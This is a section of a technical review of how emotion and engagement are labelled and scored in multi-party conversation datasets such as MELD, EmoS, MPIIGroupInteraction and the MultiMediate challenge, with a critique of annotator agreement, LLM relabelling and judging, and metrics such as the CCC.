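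MELD's sentiment labels have a kappa of 0.91, but this is weak evidence that coarser labels resolve disagreement. Sentiment follows automatically from the emotion label for everything except surprise, so the student annotators had little to disagree about.

### Labelling the same lines again

If the original annotators were careless, a fresh group should agree better. Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues tested this in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (September 2026). They had noticed that four language models made errors on the same kinds of utterance. In DailyDialog, for example, the models were wrong on roughly 45% to 50% of utterances containing a negation or an exclamation mark. They suspected that the labels were at fault, though the models could also share a weakness from training on similar text.

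Four new annotators labeled 200 utterances from each of four datasets, in samples that included every emotion. They gave each utterance one label from the dataset's own list. The original labels counted as a fifth annotator's, and the agreement score was the average Cohen's kappa across all pairs of annotators.

| Dataset | Kappa among the original annotators | Average kappa in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
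| MELD | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| IEMOCAP | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| DailyDialog | not given | 0.29 |
| EmoryNLP | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The figures for MELD and EmoryNLP match the originals to two decimal places. That is partly luck, since the people, sample and formula were different, but it is evidence against the idea that the first annotators were unusually careless. Only 35% of cases reached strong agreement, which the paper defines as four matching labels out of five, and most of those were neutral. Fear, disgust and sadness, and EmoryNLP's peaceful and powerful, mostly got three matching labels or fewer. Macro F1 therefore depends most on the labels that people agree on least, because it gives these rare emotions the same weight as common ones, which is also why it looks like the fairer measure.

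Ben Khalifa and colleagues also looked at why annotators disagree. In EmoryNLP, the utterances with two or three matching labels tended to have an unclear purpose or several purposes at once, no explicit emotion word and little helpful context. Priya's "Great" has nearly all of these features. A simple classifier that used such cues predicted whether agreement would be low, medium or high with 84% accuracy on MELD and 58% on EmoryNLP. These figures are rough because the classifier was tested on at most fifty utterances per dataset, but they suggest that much of the disagreement is predictable.

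*MELT* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o instead of human annotators to relabel about 70% of MELD for less than $10, leaving out clips shorter than a second and minor characters such as "Receptionist". The model received only the line, the speaker's name, and the season and episode numbers, without audio, video or surrounding dialogue, because the researchers expected it to have learned about *Friends* from the internet. GPT-4o changed 46.43% of the labels in the training set and 47.52% in the test set. In the test set, surprise rose from 167 utterances to 304 and fear from 42 to 103, while anger fell from 270 to 127.

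GPT-4o agreed with MELD on 52.5% of the test labels, which works out from the published counts to a kappa of about 0.38. The three students agreed with one another only slightly more, with a kappa of 0.43, so GPT-4o's disagreement with MELD doesn't necessarily mean that nearly half of MELD's labels are wrong.

Twenty people then watched the clips and chose between the old and new labels without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o's overall, and by more than 70% for anger and surprise, but were about evenly divided on fear and sadness. Jing and colleagues also trained four speech models on each set of labels and tested them on four other corpora, all recordings of acted emotion. The models trained on GPT-4o's labels did better in most of the tests. The new labels are therefore probably at least as good as the old ones for this show, but these results don't show that the method would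 work on an office meeting that nobody has written about online.

*EmoS* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also relabelled part of MELD, but with human annotators. The team selected 5,000 of the cleaner clips, again dropping any shorter than a second. Three annotators gave each clip one or more labels from a list of 28 finer emotions. The team then combined these with the original labels, using a statistical method that weights each annotator's votes by their estimated reliability. This changed 24.2% of the labels, about half the share that GPT-4o changed. The team estimated that fewer than half of the resulting labels had a confidence of 0.7 or more.

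Guo and colleagues also found outright mistakes in MELD. Some clips occur twice with different emotion labels, so a model that gives the same answer both times will be marked wrong at least once. They describe these cases as a small fraction of the changes. Most of the rest came from annotators interpreting a scene differently.

How much annotators agree depends on who they are as well as on the dataset. For the first 3,000 MELD clips, three annotators chose exactly the same set of fine-grained emotions about 31% of the time. A different trio labelled the remaining 2,000 and matched exactly only about 9% of the time. One member of the second trio gave an average of 2.31 labels per clip, while the other two gave about 1.5. All the clips came from the same sitcom, so most of the gap probably reflects the annotators' habits.

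### Keeping all the votes

A dataset can handle disagreement by storing every vote. If five people label Priya's "Great" and two choose anger, one joy, one sadness and one neutral, the label becomes anger 0.4, joy 0.2, sadness 0.2 and neutral 0.2. Researchers call this a soft label, and a model scores well if it predicts similar shares. EmoS uses soft labels for its 28 fine-grained emotions.

Soft labels need more annotators than most datasets have. With three people, as in EmoS, the share choosing an emotion can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. If 40% of all viewers would call a line angry, even a panel of five will put the share at 20% or less about a third of the time, so a model that predicted the true share exactly could still lose marks.

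When annotators label the mood of a group, their votes can scatter for two reasons. They may disagree about what one person feels, or they may agree that one person is amused and another is angry. This ambiguity hardly arises in two-person datasets. Iwata, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Temporal Modeling for Continuous Group Emotion Recognition in Multi-party Dialogues*, tried to separate the two cases. Five annotators watched 36 Japanese discussions of about six minutes, each between three members of the same laboratory. They rated the whole group's valence and arousal from -2 to +2 as the recording played, and marked stretches as "mixed" when the participants' feelings differed too much for a single rating to fit the group. For each second, the label gives the share of the annotators' time that went to each rating.

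Iwata and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and uses the same scale. Alpha was 0.30 for arousal and 0.36 for valence, but only 0.07 for mixed valence and -0.05 for mixed arousal. They then dropped any annotator whose total marked time was far from the average for that dialogue. For mixed arousal, this removed one of the five annotators in every dialogue and raised alpha to 0.27. For mixed valence, alpha reached only 0.10. Removing an outlier usually raises agreement, so the increase is not evidence that the other four annotators were right.

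The averaged marks do seem to reflect something real. Mixed valence was 0.16 when one or two of the three people were laughing and 0.06 when all three were. The models that Iwata and colleagues trained also made larger errors on valence and arousal in the mixed stretches. But one annotator's opinion on whether a group is emotionally divided is close to useless, and this is one of the things a meeting facilitator would most like to know.

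### Accepting any label that a person gave

A simpler rule counts an answer as correct if at least one annotator chose it. Ben Khalifa and colleagues scored eight language models this way on their relabelled utterances. Accuracy ranged from 79% to 93% on MELD and from 74% to 93% on EmoryNLP. LLaMA-70B reached 84% on MELD and 80% on EmoryNLP. Its weighted F1 had been 62.8 and 35.5 against the original single labels on the full test sets.

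Part of this rise is deserved, because the old scoring marked reasonable answers wrong. But the new rule also accepts some unreasonable ones. If five annotators use three of the seven labels between them, a random guess passes 3/7, or 43%, of the time. If they use four, it passes 57% of the time. The test therefore gets easier as annotators disagree more. It also gets easier as researchers add annotators, because an extra person can add accepted labels but can't remove any. This is consistent with LLaMA-70B gaining most on EmoryNLP, where agreement is lowest.

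A program that always answers "neutral" does even better than a random guess. It passes on every line that at least one of the five people labeled neutral. On MELD's full test set, that would be at least the 48% of lines whose original label is neutral, and probably many more. The eight models also lean toward neutral. On MELD, 83% of the answers on which the models agreed with one another were neutral or positive, and they still tended to miss fear and disgust.

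Giving each label credit equal to its share of the annotators' votes would fix most of this. For Priya's "Great", anger would earn 0.4 of a point, joy 0.2 and disgust nothing. A random guess among seven labels would then earn 1/7 of a point on average, however much the annotators disagree. No model could get full marks on an ambiguous line, so the score should appear next to the highest possible score.

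### Asking a language model whether a label is plausible

Re-annotating whole datasets is expensive, and Ben Khalifa and colleagues propose using a language model as a judge instead. They give the model an utterance, the conversation around it and one emotion, and ask whether that emotion is plausible. They repeat the question for each emotion on the list, so an utterance can have several plausible labels. They tested six models, whose agreement with the human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.56 on MELD and from 0.43 to 0.53 on EmoryNLP.

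Ben Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable and do not accept emotions arbitrarily, citing low false positive rates. However, the reported false positive rate equals one minus the accuracy for every judge on every dataset. It therefore looks like an overall error rate, which doesn't measure how often a judge accepts an emotion that nobody chose.

Based on the other figures, a judge seems about as lenient as the any-label rule. On MELD, LLaMA-70B had a recall of 79% and an accuracy of 81%. If people used three of the seven labels for an utterance, a judge with those rates would accept about 2.4 of those three and 0.7 of the other four. It would accept about three of the seven labels in total, so a random guess would pass about 44% of the time.

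The judging may also be circular, because LLaMA-70B and Gemma-27B are both judges and tested models. The eight tested models gave the same answer on 69% of MELD utterances, so a judge will probably find a similar model's answer plausible even when both are wrong. Such a judge could cheaply flag answers that make no sense, but people would have to check it on every new type of conversation before anyone used its verdicts to rank systems.

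### Why researchers keep the old labels

Despite these faults, researchers have a good reason to keep using MELD's original labels. Systems built years apart can be compared on a benchmark only if its answers stay the same. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Multimodal Language Analysis?*, combined nine datasets into a test with 61,016 utterances. For emotion on MELD, they kept the seven labels and the original 2,610 test utterances, so they could compare their results with an earlier system's published score without running that system again.

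Repairing MELD makes new results hard to compare with earlier ones. Before testing their system, Wang and Beigi (2025), in *Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, removed clips in which the speaker was off screen or facing away, as in phone calls, or the sound didn't match the transcript. They also corrected speaker names that covered several people, such as "Waiter". Their system's accuracy was 64.8%. Other systems reach about 70% on the full test set, but these results can't be ranked because the removed clips may have been harder or easier than average. MELT and EmoS each cover yet another subset.

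The old labels are easiest to defend for measuring large differences. The 17-point rise in macro F1 on MELD between 2018 and 2026 is too big to be a product of noisy labels. The old labels are hard to defend for measuring gaps of a point or two between recent systems if most of them are one vote away from changing. It is sensible to keep reporting the old score alongside a second one based on all the votes. This takes little extra work once somebody has collected the votes for the standard test set.

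### What the participants themselves report

All the labels so far come from people outside the conversation, and adding more of these labels won't show what Priya felt. Researchers can ask the participants instead, as they did for the test of when an AI should join a group chat. Participants may forget what they felt, tidy up their account of it or be unable to name it, but their reports measure something that observers can only infer.

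Some group corpora include self-reports. For *GroupAffect-4*, Seikavandi, Modica and colleagues (2026) recorded ten groups of four people, most of them strangers, for about 70 minutes each. The groups pooled information, negotiated, brainstormed and played a game in which each person chose how much to contribute to a common pot. At set points, everyone rated their own valence, arousal and, in most tasks, dominance on a nine-point scale. The ratings are 98.8% complete. After each task, participants also rated how dominant and trustworthy the others had seemed.

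Seikavandi and colleagues list several earlier small-group corpora with self-reports, though the widely used AMI meetings have none. Researchers can't yet use GroupAffect-4 to measure how far self-reports and observers' labels diverge, because the first release has no video from which outsiders could rate the same people's faces. A rating given at the end of a negotiation also covers several minutes, whereas each of MELD's labels covers a single line of dialogue.

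The most direct comparison in groups concerns memory. Tsfasman (2026), in *Towards predicting memory in multimodal group interactions*, recorded 15 groups of strangers discussing the Covid-19 pandemic by video call. Each group met three times over two weeks, for about 45 minutes each time. After a session, participants wrote down the moments they remembered and marked them in the recording. Outside observers rated the group's pleasure and arousal from moment to moment. *Dynamics of Collective Group Affect* (2024) describes this rating procedure for the same discussions.

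Psychologists have found repeatedly that people remember emotional events better than neutral ones, so if observers' ratings captured what participants felt, they should line up with the moments participants remembered. Tsfasman compared this match with three chance baselines. The ratings matched the remembered moments better than random numbers did, even when the random numbers were limited to the range of the real ratings. But they did no better than the same ratings shuffled in time. *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025), the paper version of this study, attributes the advantage in the first two comparisons to the distribution of the ratings. The observers' ratings had no reliable connection with what participants remembered.

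In the same thesis, standard classifiers that used gaze and speaking patterns predicted the memorable moments better than chance, so the memory reports were not too noisy to match anything. But memory is different from emotion, and Tsfasman did not compare the observers' ratings with the participants' own reports of their feelings. The observers may have misread the groups, or feelings in a polite video call may be too mild to affect memory. In either case, this study does not support meeting tools that use observed emotion to pick out the moments that mattered to people.

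No study described here measures the gap between felt and observed emotion in a group, utterance by utterance. Evidence from two-person conversations suggests that the gap is large for some emotions. For *Let's Go Real Talk* (2024), 25 people watched or listened to 70 utterances by actors and guessed the intended emotion. They correctly identified neutral 88% of the time and happiness 75%, but fear only 39%, and they mistook fear for surprise 22% of the time. The team then removed recordings by the actors whom people misread most. This makes the data cleaner but excludes people whose feelings are hard to see, some of whom will be in any real meeting.

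Researchers have to collect people's own emotion labels and outside raters' labels independently if they want to compare them. *CG-MER* (2025), a dataset of two-person card games, has emotion labels from the player, the partner and three outside raters. But the outside raters worked from the players' own labels, so agreement between those two sets would prove little.

*Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (Tanaka, Uehara and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,002 written conversations in Japanese in which participants described their own feelings in a sentence immediately after sending each message. Models then read the conversations and tried to write the same descriptions. Another model split both sets of descriptions into separate claims and checked which ones matched. GPT-4.1 recovered 42% of what people had reported, but the reports supported only 15% of its claims, partly because it made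 3.4 claims per message while people made 1.35. Its F1 was 14.0, and a smaller model fine-tuned on the data reached 14.3.

The scoring is strict because a correct emotion with an unconfirmed reason gets no credit. Tanaka and colleagues did not report how well human readers do at the same task, so it is unclear whether the models are poor at reading feelings or the feelings were mostly not in the text.

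## Engagement: how involved each person is, moment by moment

Engagement is how involved a participant is in an interaction at a given moment. A human or machine facilitator needs some idea of whether each person is taking part, even if it never learns whether they feel tired or hurt, because it may have to draw them back in.

Bohus and Horvitz (2009) give two definitions of engagement in *Models for Multiparty Engagement in Open-World Dialog*. Sidner and colleagues define it as the process by which people start, maintain and end their perceived connection during a shared activity. Peters defines it as the value a participant places on being with the others and continuing the interaction. Datasets that score each participant separately are closer to Peters's definition, because it describes one person rather than a connection between people. However, raters can see only outward signs of what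 a participant values.

Attention is narrower than engagement. Tom can watch Mara's face while planning his weekend, and Priya can stare at the table because she is working out what the present will cost. Interest usually concerns the topic. Priya may find restaurants boring but still work hard at choosing one with her friends.

Researchers may measure talkativeness instead of engagement because it is easy to count. In *ConversAR* (2025), language learners practised Spanish with a group of AI characters in augmented reality. A researcher counted each learner's turns as behavioural engagement and their backchannels (short listener responses, such as "mm-hm" or a nod) as social engagement. The researcher recorded no backchannels, so every learner scored zero for social engagement, however carefully they had listened.

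Agreement differs from engagement, since a person can be highly engaged while objecting angrily, or nod agreeably as a polite way of staying out of the conversation. A nod may mean "yes" or only "I'm listening". In *MULTIMEDIATE '22*, Müller, Dietz and colleagues (2022) had three annotators rate 7,234 backchannels from group discussions on a separate scale, from total disagreement (-1) to total agreement (1). The ratings centred between 0 and 0.5, so a typical backchannel expressed only mild agreement.

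Silent listeners and people who keep talking after others stop responding are hard cases for any measure of engagement. Suppose the friends meet again, and for ten minutes Tom says nothing but follows every word and could repeat who promised what. Jonas talks for most of that time about his new flat and doesn't notice that the others have stopped answering. A count of turns would rate Jonas as far more engaged. By Peters's definition, Tom is probably more engaged, because he wants to be part of this conversation, while Jonas would talk to anyone. By Sidner's definition, Jonas is losing his connection with the group, since nobody is responding to him. A good measure should therefore rate Tom above Jonas, but several that researchers have used would not.

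### Who is in the conversation, and how far

Bohus and Horvitz built a kiosk with an animated face that played a trivia game with passers-by, and it had to work out who was in the conversation as people came and went. The system tracks each person's engagement state, action and intention. The engagement state is whether the person is in the conversation. The engagement action is what they are doing about it, such as joining or leaving. The engagement intention is whether they would respond if the system tried to start a conversation with them.

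Both sides must join for an engagement to start, but either side can end it alone. The system infers actions from explicit cues, such as a greeting or a person walking up and facing the screen, and intentions from subtler ones, such as a person's path through the room. A woman waiting behind the current player is not engaged and has taken no action, but her pacing and brief glances suggest she intends to play.

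The model was designed to decide whom to talk to, and a yes-or-no state is enough for that. In a meeting, it would count both Tom and Jonas as engaged because neither has left, so telling them apart requires degrees of involvement.

*Gaze and Conversational Engagement in Multiparty Video Conversation* (Bednařík, Eivazi and Hradiš, 2012) proposed a scheme for annotating levels of engagement in group video calls. Their program classified the level correctly in 74% of cases using only eye-tracking data. The paper's full title mentions high and low levels, so the program was probably classifying between two levels, where random guessing would be right half the time. According to a later paper's summary of the findings, less engaged participants looked at the same person for long periods, while engaged ones looked at more people for a shorter time each.

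A prediction challenge called *CEP* used recordings of calls between one remote participant and a group sharing a room. It divided engagement into four levels (conversing, responding, following and no interest). The scoring rule penalized mistaking "responding" for "conversing" less than mistaking "no interest" for "conversing", because the first two levels are more similar. But the levels depend on speaking as well as involvement, so Tom can never be rated above "following", however closely he listens, while Jonas would probably be rated "conversing".

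### Judging people who aren't speaking

In *Deciphering the Silent Participant*, Oertel, Funes Mora and colleagues (2015) studied how observers judge people who are silent in a group conversation. They recorded five sessions of about an hour, each with a postdoctoral researcher interviewing three doctoral students for a scholarship. Volunteers then watched 15-second clips without sound and judged one silent person in each. They were asked to call that person an attentive listener if they seemed most likely to speak next, a side participant if they seemed likely to speak at some point but probably not next, and a bystander if the group didn't expect them to speak soon. The volunteers also rated the person's engagement from 1 to 7.

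At least three volunteers chose the same category for 68% of the 386 clips that three or more had judged. Attentive listeners received the highest engagement ratings and bystanders the lowest. The three types differed in how much the speaker looked at them, but not significantly in how much they looked at the speaker. Attentive listeners also nodded and murmured more than bystanders, and looked down less.

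This suggests that observers judge a listener partly by how others treat him. For example, an observer may rate Tom as less engaged because Jonas never looks at him. The categories also define listening by whether a person expects to speak, so Tom counts as a bystander when he has no plans to speak, even if he follows everything.

How recently a listener had spoken also influenced the judgements, although the volunteers saw only 15 seconds of each person. A program given only the time since the listener last spoke chose the right category 52.8% of the time, and adding gaze and backchannels raised this to 64.4%. However, bystanders made up 45% of the clear cases. When Oertel and colleagues used equal numbers of each type, accuracy fell to 54.1%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The students also all had a reason to look attentive, because they knew the interviewer was assessing them.

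### A value for every video frame

A single rating for a 15-second clip can miss changes in engagement within the clip, and a four-level scale can miss small changes. Many recent datasets therefore use continuous annotation. A rater watches one participant and moves a value up or down as the recording plays, and the software stores the value for every video frame. *MULTIMEDIATE '23* (Müller, Balazia and colleagues, 2023) used a scale from 0, the lowest engagement, to 1, the highest. At 25 frames a second, each rater produces 30,000 values for twenty minutes of one person.

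Two to seven people (3.6 on average) rated each session, and the mean of their curves became the correct answer. Averaging hides disagreement, just as majority voting does for emotion. If two raters both give Tom 0.5, the label is the same as if one gave him 0.8, seeing a careful listener, and the other gave him 0.2, seeing a man who has given up. The 2023 paper gives no figure for how closely the raters agreed on engagement, so readers cannot compare a model's score with a human rater's.

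Raters differ in skill as well as opinion. *Knowing Your Annotator* proposes giving each rater two one-minute clips with a known correct curve, one for sight and one for hearing, before they rate engagement in videos of computer games. Such a test can screen out people who are careless with the controls, but it can't establish the right curve for Tom.

*RoomReader* (Reverdy, O'Connor Russell and colleagues, 2022) contains recordings of 30 group video calls in which a tutor led students through a guessing game. Raters scored engagement from -2 to 2, where 2 means high engagement, 0 means passive behaviour and -2 means active disruption. This scale handles off-task talk better than one from 0 to 1, because raters can score it below silence. But a silent student who follows everything will still tend to score near 0, as will one who is daydreaming.

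In RoomReader, each rater watched one student's video at a time while hearing the whole group. This kept the other students' faces from influencing the rating, but the rater also couldn't see whether anyone was looking at that student. After each call, the students rated their own engagement, and the tutors and raters answered the same questions about them. Comparing these ratings could show how often quiet students who felt involved looked passive to the tutors and raters.

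### How to compare two curves

When the labels form a curve, a model also predicts a curve, and researchers need to measure how close the two are. Ordinary correlation is too generous because it looks only at whether the curves rise and fall together. A model that always predicts half the true value would have a perfect correlation of 1. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) also penalises differences in level and spread:

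CCC = 2ρσ_xσ_y / (σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the raters' curve x and the model's curve y, σ_x and σ_y are their standard deviations, and μ_x and μ_y are their means. A CCC of 1 means the curves are identical.

Suppose Tom's rated engagement has a standard deviation of 0.2, and a model predicts a curve of the same shape with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean 0.1 too low. The correlation is 1. The top of the fraction is 2 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the bottom is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06, so the CCC is 0.67. With the right mean, it would be 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80. A model that predicts a constant value has no spread, so it scores 0 even if that value is Tom's exact average.

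The CCC penalizes small errors heavily when a person's engagement hardly changes. If the true and predicted curves have the same shape and a standard deviation of 0.02, but the prediction is 0.05 too high throughout, the CCC is 0.0008 / 0.0033 = 0.24, although few people would notice an error of that size on a scale from 0 to 1.

The result also depends on whether researchers compute a CCC for each person or a single CCC over everyone's frames. Suppose people's average engagement varies with a standard deviation of 0.15, and each person's engagement varies around their own average with a standard deviation of 0.10. A model that always predicts each person's exact average would score 0 for each person separately, but 2 × 0.0225 / (0.0325 + 0.0225) = 0.82 with all frames pooled. A model could therefore get a high pooled score by predicting who tends to be engaged, without detecting when someone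 becomes less engaged.

### Group discussions and expert–novice conversations

The main group corpus with this kind of label is MPIIGroupInteraction. It has 22 German discussions of about 20 minutes, each between three or four people, plus six more that the researchers held back for testing. Eight cameras and four microphones recorded the participants, who sat face to face. For the original 22, the researchers chose the topic on which the group's members disagreed most. For the six test discussions, they picked a topic at random and asked people to take opposing sides. People defending an assigned opinion may be less involved than people defending their own, or may only act as if they cared.

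Researchers have also used the corpus to detect low rapport and emerging leaders. Müller, Balazia and colleagues (2024) added the engagement labels later, in *MULTIMEDIATE '24*, for only 12 discussions. Six of these, with 21 participants, form the validation set, which teams use to check and adjust their models. The other six, with 23 participants, form the test set.

MultiMediate is a yearly competition in which teams predict behaviour in conversations. Its training data for engagement comes mainly from NoXi, a corpus of two-person conversations held through screens. In each one, an expert who is keen to explain a subject talks with a novice who wants to hear about it. The researchers matched the pairs by shared interests and sometimes interrupted the novice on purpose to see how the expert would react. NoXi contains about 25 hours of conversation in eight languages. An extension, NoXi-J,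 has Japanese and Chinese conversations recorded in Japan and China.

The group corpus has more people in each conversation than NoXi, and they share a room, argue, and have no expert among them. *Generalizable Engagement Estimation in Conversation via Domain Prompting and Parallel Attention* (2025), which describes the 2025 winner, points out that they also sit, whereas people in NoXi mostly stand. If a model trained on NoXi scores lower on the group corpus, the drop doesn't show which of these differences caused it.

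### What the MultiMediate scores show

In the first results on the group corpus, from 2024, the organisers' baseline, a small neural network trained only on NoXi, had a CCC of 0.64 on new NoXi conversations and 0.09 on the group discussions. The best team reached 0.59 on the groups. *Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture* (Funk, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round, in which 13 teams took part. The table compares CCC scores from the two rounds and from the 2025 winner.

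| System | NoXi | NoXi, other languages | NoXi-J | Group corpus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 2024 | 0.64 | 0.51 | – | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Best team, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.73 | – | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Overall winner, 2025 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Baseline, 2026 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Overall winner, 2026 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Best on the group corpus, 2026 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

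USTC_IAT_United had the highest score on the group corpus, 0.75, and the highest average on the continuous task, 0.74. The team extended the 2025 winner's model to handle several people and adapted it to the group corpus using a few examples.

Funk and colleagues remark that "progress seems to be plateauing", and note that the best NoXi score rose by only 0.03 in a year. That is a fair description of results on two-person conversations. On the group corpus, which is harder, the best score rose from 0.59 in 2024 to 0.75 in 2026, and there still seems to be room for improvement. But its test set has only 23 people, so a few unusual participants could account for a difference between two teams.

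The baseline's jump from 0.09 to 0.45 is less impressive than it looks. In 2026 the organisers tried ten sets of input features and chose the best on the test data. They acknowledge that this makes the baseline an upper bound for that kind of network. The chosen set has 88 simple voice measurements, such as pitch and loudness. None of the other nine sets scored above 0.12 on the group corpus. In 2024 a similar set, used with a similar network, scored only 0.15 on the same corpus.

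The organisers used hand-marked records of who was speaking when to separate the voices in the group discussions before extracting audio features. A live system wouldn't have these records, which let a model tell exactly when each participant was talking. If raters tended to give higher engagement values to people who were speaking, a model could do well just by detecting speech. This may explain why the voice measurements did so much better than video.

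In that case a good score would partly measure talkativeness. The published results don't separate the moments when a participant is speaking from those when he is silent, so even the system that scored 0.75 might be good at recognising speakers and bad at telling Tom from a daydreamer. The organisers could settle this by calculating a separate CCC for the silent stretches from the predictions they already have.

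Group conversation is also a small part of the benchmark. In 2026 it supplied 12 German sessions out of 195, about four hours of talk. The official training set contains only two-person conversations, though teams may also train on the six group sessions used for validation. The group corpus counts for a sixth of the overall score, because it is one of four corpora that contribute equally to the average CCC, which makes up two thirds of the score. The other third comes from recordings of children at play. A team could therefore do well in MultiMediate without doing well on groups, and the overall winner in 2026 scored exactly the same on the group corpus as the 2025 winner.

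### Categories for children's play

The children's recordings, new in 2026, come from the PInSoRo corpus. Pairs of children, or one child and a robot, play freely around a touchscreen table for about 39 minutes, and some of them hardly speak. These are not group conversations, but their labels usefully separate task engagement from social engagement. Task engagement is labelled as playing with a goal, playing aimlessly, seeking an adult or not playing. Social engagement is labelled as solitary, onlooker, parallel (playing alongside another child), associative or cooperative.

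The adult scales have no equivalent of "onlooker", the label for a child who watches another play without joining in. The label separates her from children who ignore everybody and from children who cooperate. A similar scheme for meetings could record that one person is watching closely while another is busy with a topic of his own, but it would lose the small changes that a curve of engagement over time can show.

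Models have difficulty predicting these labels. Scores are measured as Cohen's kappa between the model's labels and the human ones. The best team averaged 0.52, against 0.16 for the baseline, and no other team scored above 0.46. Even these scores overstate how well the models would do in real conversation, because the test counts only the frames on which all the annotators agreed. This leaves out unclear moments, as MELD does by removing unclear lines. For privacy reasons, the organisers share only features extracted from these sessions, not the video.

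Funk and colleagues combine the scores for the two tasks, arguing that CCC and kappa are comparable because both range from -1 to 1. This is a weak reason, because a CCC of 0.5 on a smooth curve and a kappa of 0.5 on five categories do not mean equally good performance. Combining the scores affects the ranking. USTC_IAT_United had the best average on the continuous task but came fourth overall among the published systems because its average kappa was 0.22.

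### A score for the whole group

Each of these scores describes one person, but a facilitator might prefer a single score for the group. The simplest is the average, which adds nothing to the individual scores and loses some of their information. Four people at 0.5 have the same average as two at 1 and two at 0, although only in the second group have half the members disengaged completely. A group score is useful when it records something the individual scores miss. For instance, if Mara and Tom settle the table while Priya and Jonas argue about the present, all four may be fully engaged even though the group conversation has stopped.

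Researchers have long wanted a measure of group engagement. In *On the use of multimodal cues*, Oertel, Scherer and Campbell (2011) tried to predict a whole group's degree of involvement from gaze, blinking and tone of voice. In *How Do We React to Context?*, Bonin, Bock and Campbell (2012) annotated individual and group involvement separately in a casual conversation, on the premise that a group is more than the sum of its parts. In *A Preliminary Exploration of Group Social Engagement Level Recognition*, Huang and Campbell used 281 minutes of casual talk among four people and found that video predicted the group's level slightly better than sound, and that combining the two worked best. These studies are small, and none established a benchmark that others use.

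A more recent paper, *Human-Inspired Social Engagement Analysis via Interpretable Mutual Visual Attention* (Fatima, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026), builds the group score from who looks at whom. It estimates each person's head direction in every video frame. Two people count as a mutual pair if their heads point at each other to within 15 degrees. Each person's index, which runs from 0 to 100, is a weighted share of frames, in which mutual looking counts 1, looking at somebody who doesn't look back counts 0.30, and being looked at without looking back counts 0.05.

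If Tom listens silently and watches the others throughout, but nobody looks back at him, his index is 30. If Jonas talks while looking at the ceiling and the others watch him, Jonas's index is 5. The index therefore ranks the silent listener above the talker, which most of the other measures fail to do. But Tom still scores far below two people who exchange glances about lunch, and the researchers chose the weights themselves.

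The group score adds up the mutual pairs and one-way looks in every frame and divides the total by a theoretical maximum. For four people the maximum is two mutual pairs, so four friends would score a perfect 100 if they split into two private conversations, when a group score ought to fall. Fatima and colleagues report plausible values for a few videos, such as 80.6 for a family doing something together and 31.8 for a class in which each pupil works alone, but they leave a quantitative test of the indices for future work. The gaze recognition that the score depends on is also unreliable. The system's average F1 for recognising mutual looks, one-way looks and no contact was 0.58 for pairs and 0.50 for groups of three.

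The largest set of group labels comes from classrooms. Nguyen and Chew (2026), in *Social-Qwen*, use a dataset of 7,462 ten-second clips of six to eight students. An expert rated each clip as low, medium or high engagement, and the final label also reflects the students' self-reports. Nguyen and Chew's system first describes each student, including their emotion, movements and gaze, then judges the group from these descriptions. It learned to write them by imitating a larger model, because the dataset has no labels for individuals.

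The version that described gaze and movement got 99.6% of the 749 test clips right. The same model trained to judge the group directly got 96.8%, and the larger model, without any training on this dataset, got 52.7%. Describing individuals first therefore reduced the errors from 24 clips to 3. But 99.6% is suspiciously high for a judgement that depends on opinion. If the researchers divided the clips at random, as happened with the group-chat dataset MUIR, a test clip will often have a near-twin in the training set from a few seconds earlier. The system may also have learned to recognise the phase of the lesson, since every 70-minute lesson follows the same plan of introduction, lecture, group task and debriefing. Group engagement in this dataset also means focus on the class activity, which silent students can share without any conversation.

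Individual and group engagement also influence each other. In the thesis *Non-Verbal Information Estimation in Multi-Party Human-Robot/Virtual Human Interaction*, Zhang (2023) estimated how engaged elderly people were in 43 videos of conversations with a robot. Signals from the side participants contributed considerably to these estimates. Such signals can improve the prediction even if the system doesn't produce a group score.

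A fairer test of a group score needs conversations in which people address each other. Nguyen and Chew have made a start with 318 clips from a film discussion, a debate and a quiz, which three experts labelled for group engagement and, separately, for group harmony. They report that their system performed consistently on this set without further training. People in a heated debate can be engaged without being in harmony, so comparing the two labels could also show whether the experts were judging involvement or only how well people seemed to get on.

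## Dialogue understanding: who speaks to whom, and about what

A system could rate Tom's engagement correctly without being able to follow the conversation itself. Researchers test that second ability with several narrower tasks, each with its own labels. To see them side by side, suppose the friends' planning chat runs on a little longer. In message 1, Mara reports the free table and asks "Can you ring them?" In message 2, Jonas asks who is collecting for the present. Message 3 is Priya's "I did it last time", and message 4 is Mara's "So is that a yes?" In message 5, Priya writes "No, I meant the present", and in message 6 Jonas writes "I'll ring them now." A careful annotator might label the chat like this:

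| Message | Speaker | Addressee | Replies to | Dialogue act | Discourse relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mara | everyone, or someone she hasn't named | – | request | – |
| 2 | Jonas | everyone | – | question | – |
| 3 | Priya | Jonas | 2 | refusal | question and answer |
| 4 | Mara | Priya | 3 | question | clarification question |
| 5 | Priya | Mara | 4 | answer | question and answer |
| 6 | Jonas | Mara | 1 | acceptance | acknowledgement |

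Speaker identification fills in the second column when the record doesn't name the speakers, and addressee recognition fills in the third. Disentanglement sorts the messages into threads. Messages 1 and 6 are about the restaurant table, and 2 to 5 are mostly about the gift. A dialogue act is what an utterance does, such as asking or refusing. Discourse parsing links each utterance to the earlier one it responds to and names the relation between them. Question answering checks the result with questions such as "Who is ringing the restaurant?" (Jonas) or "Who is collecting the money?" (not stated in the chat).

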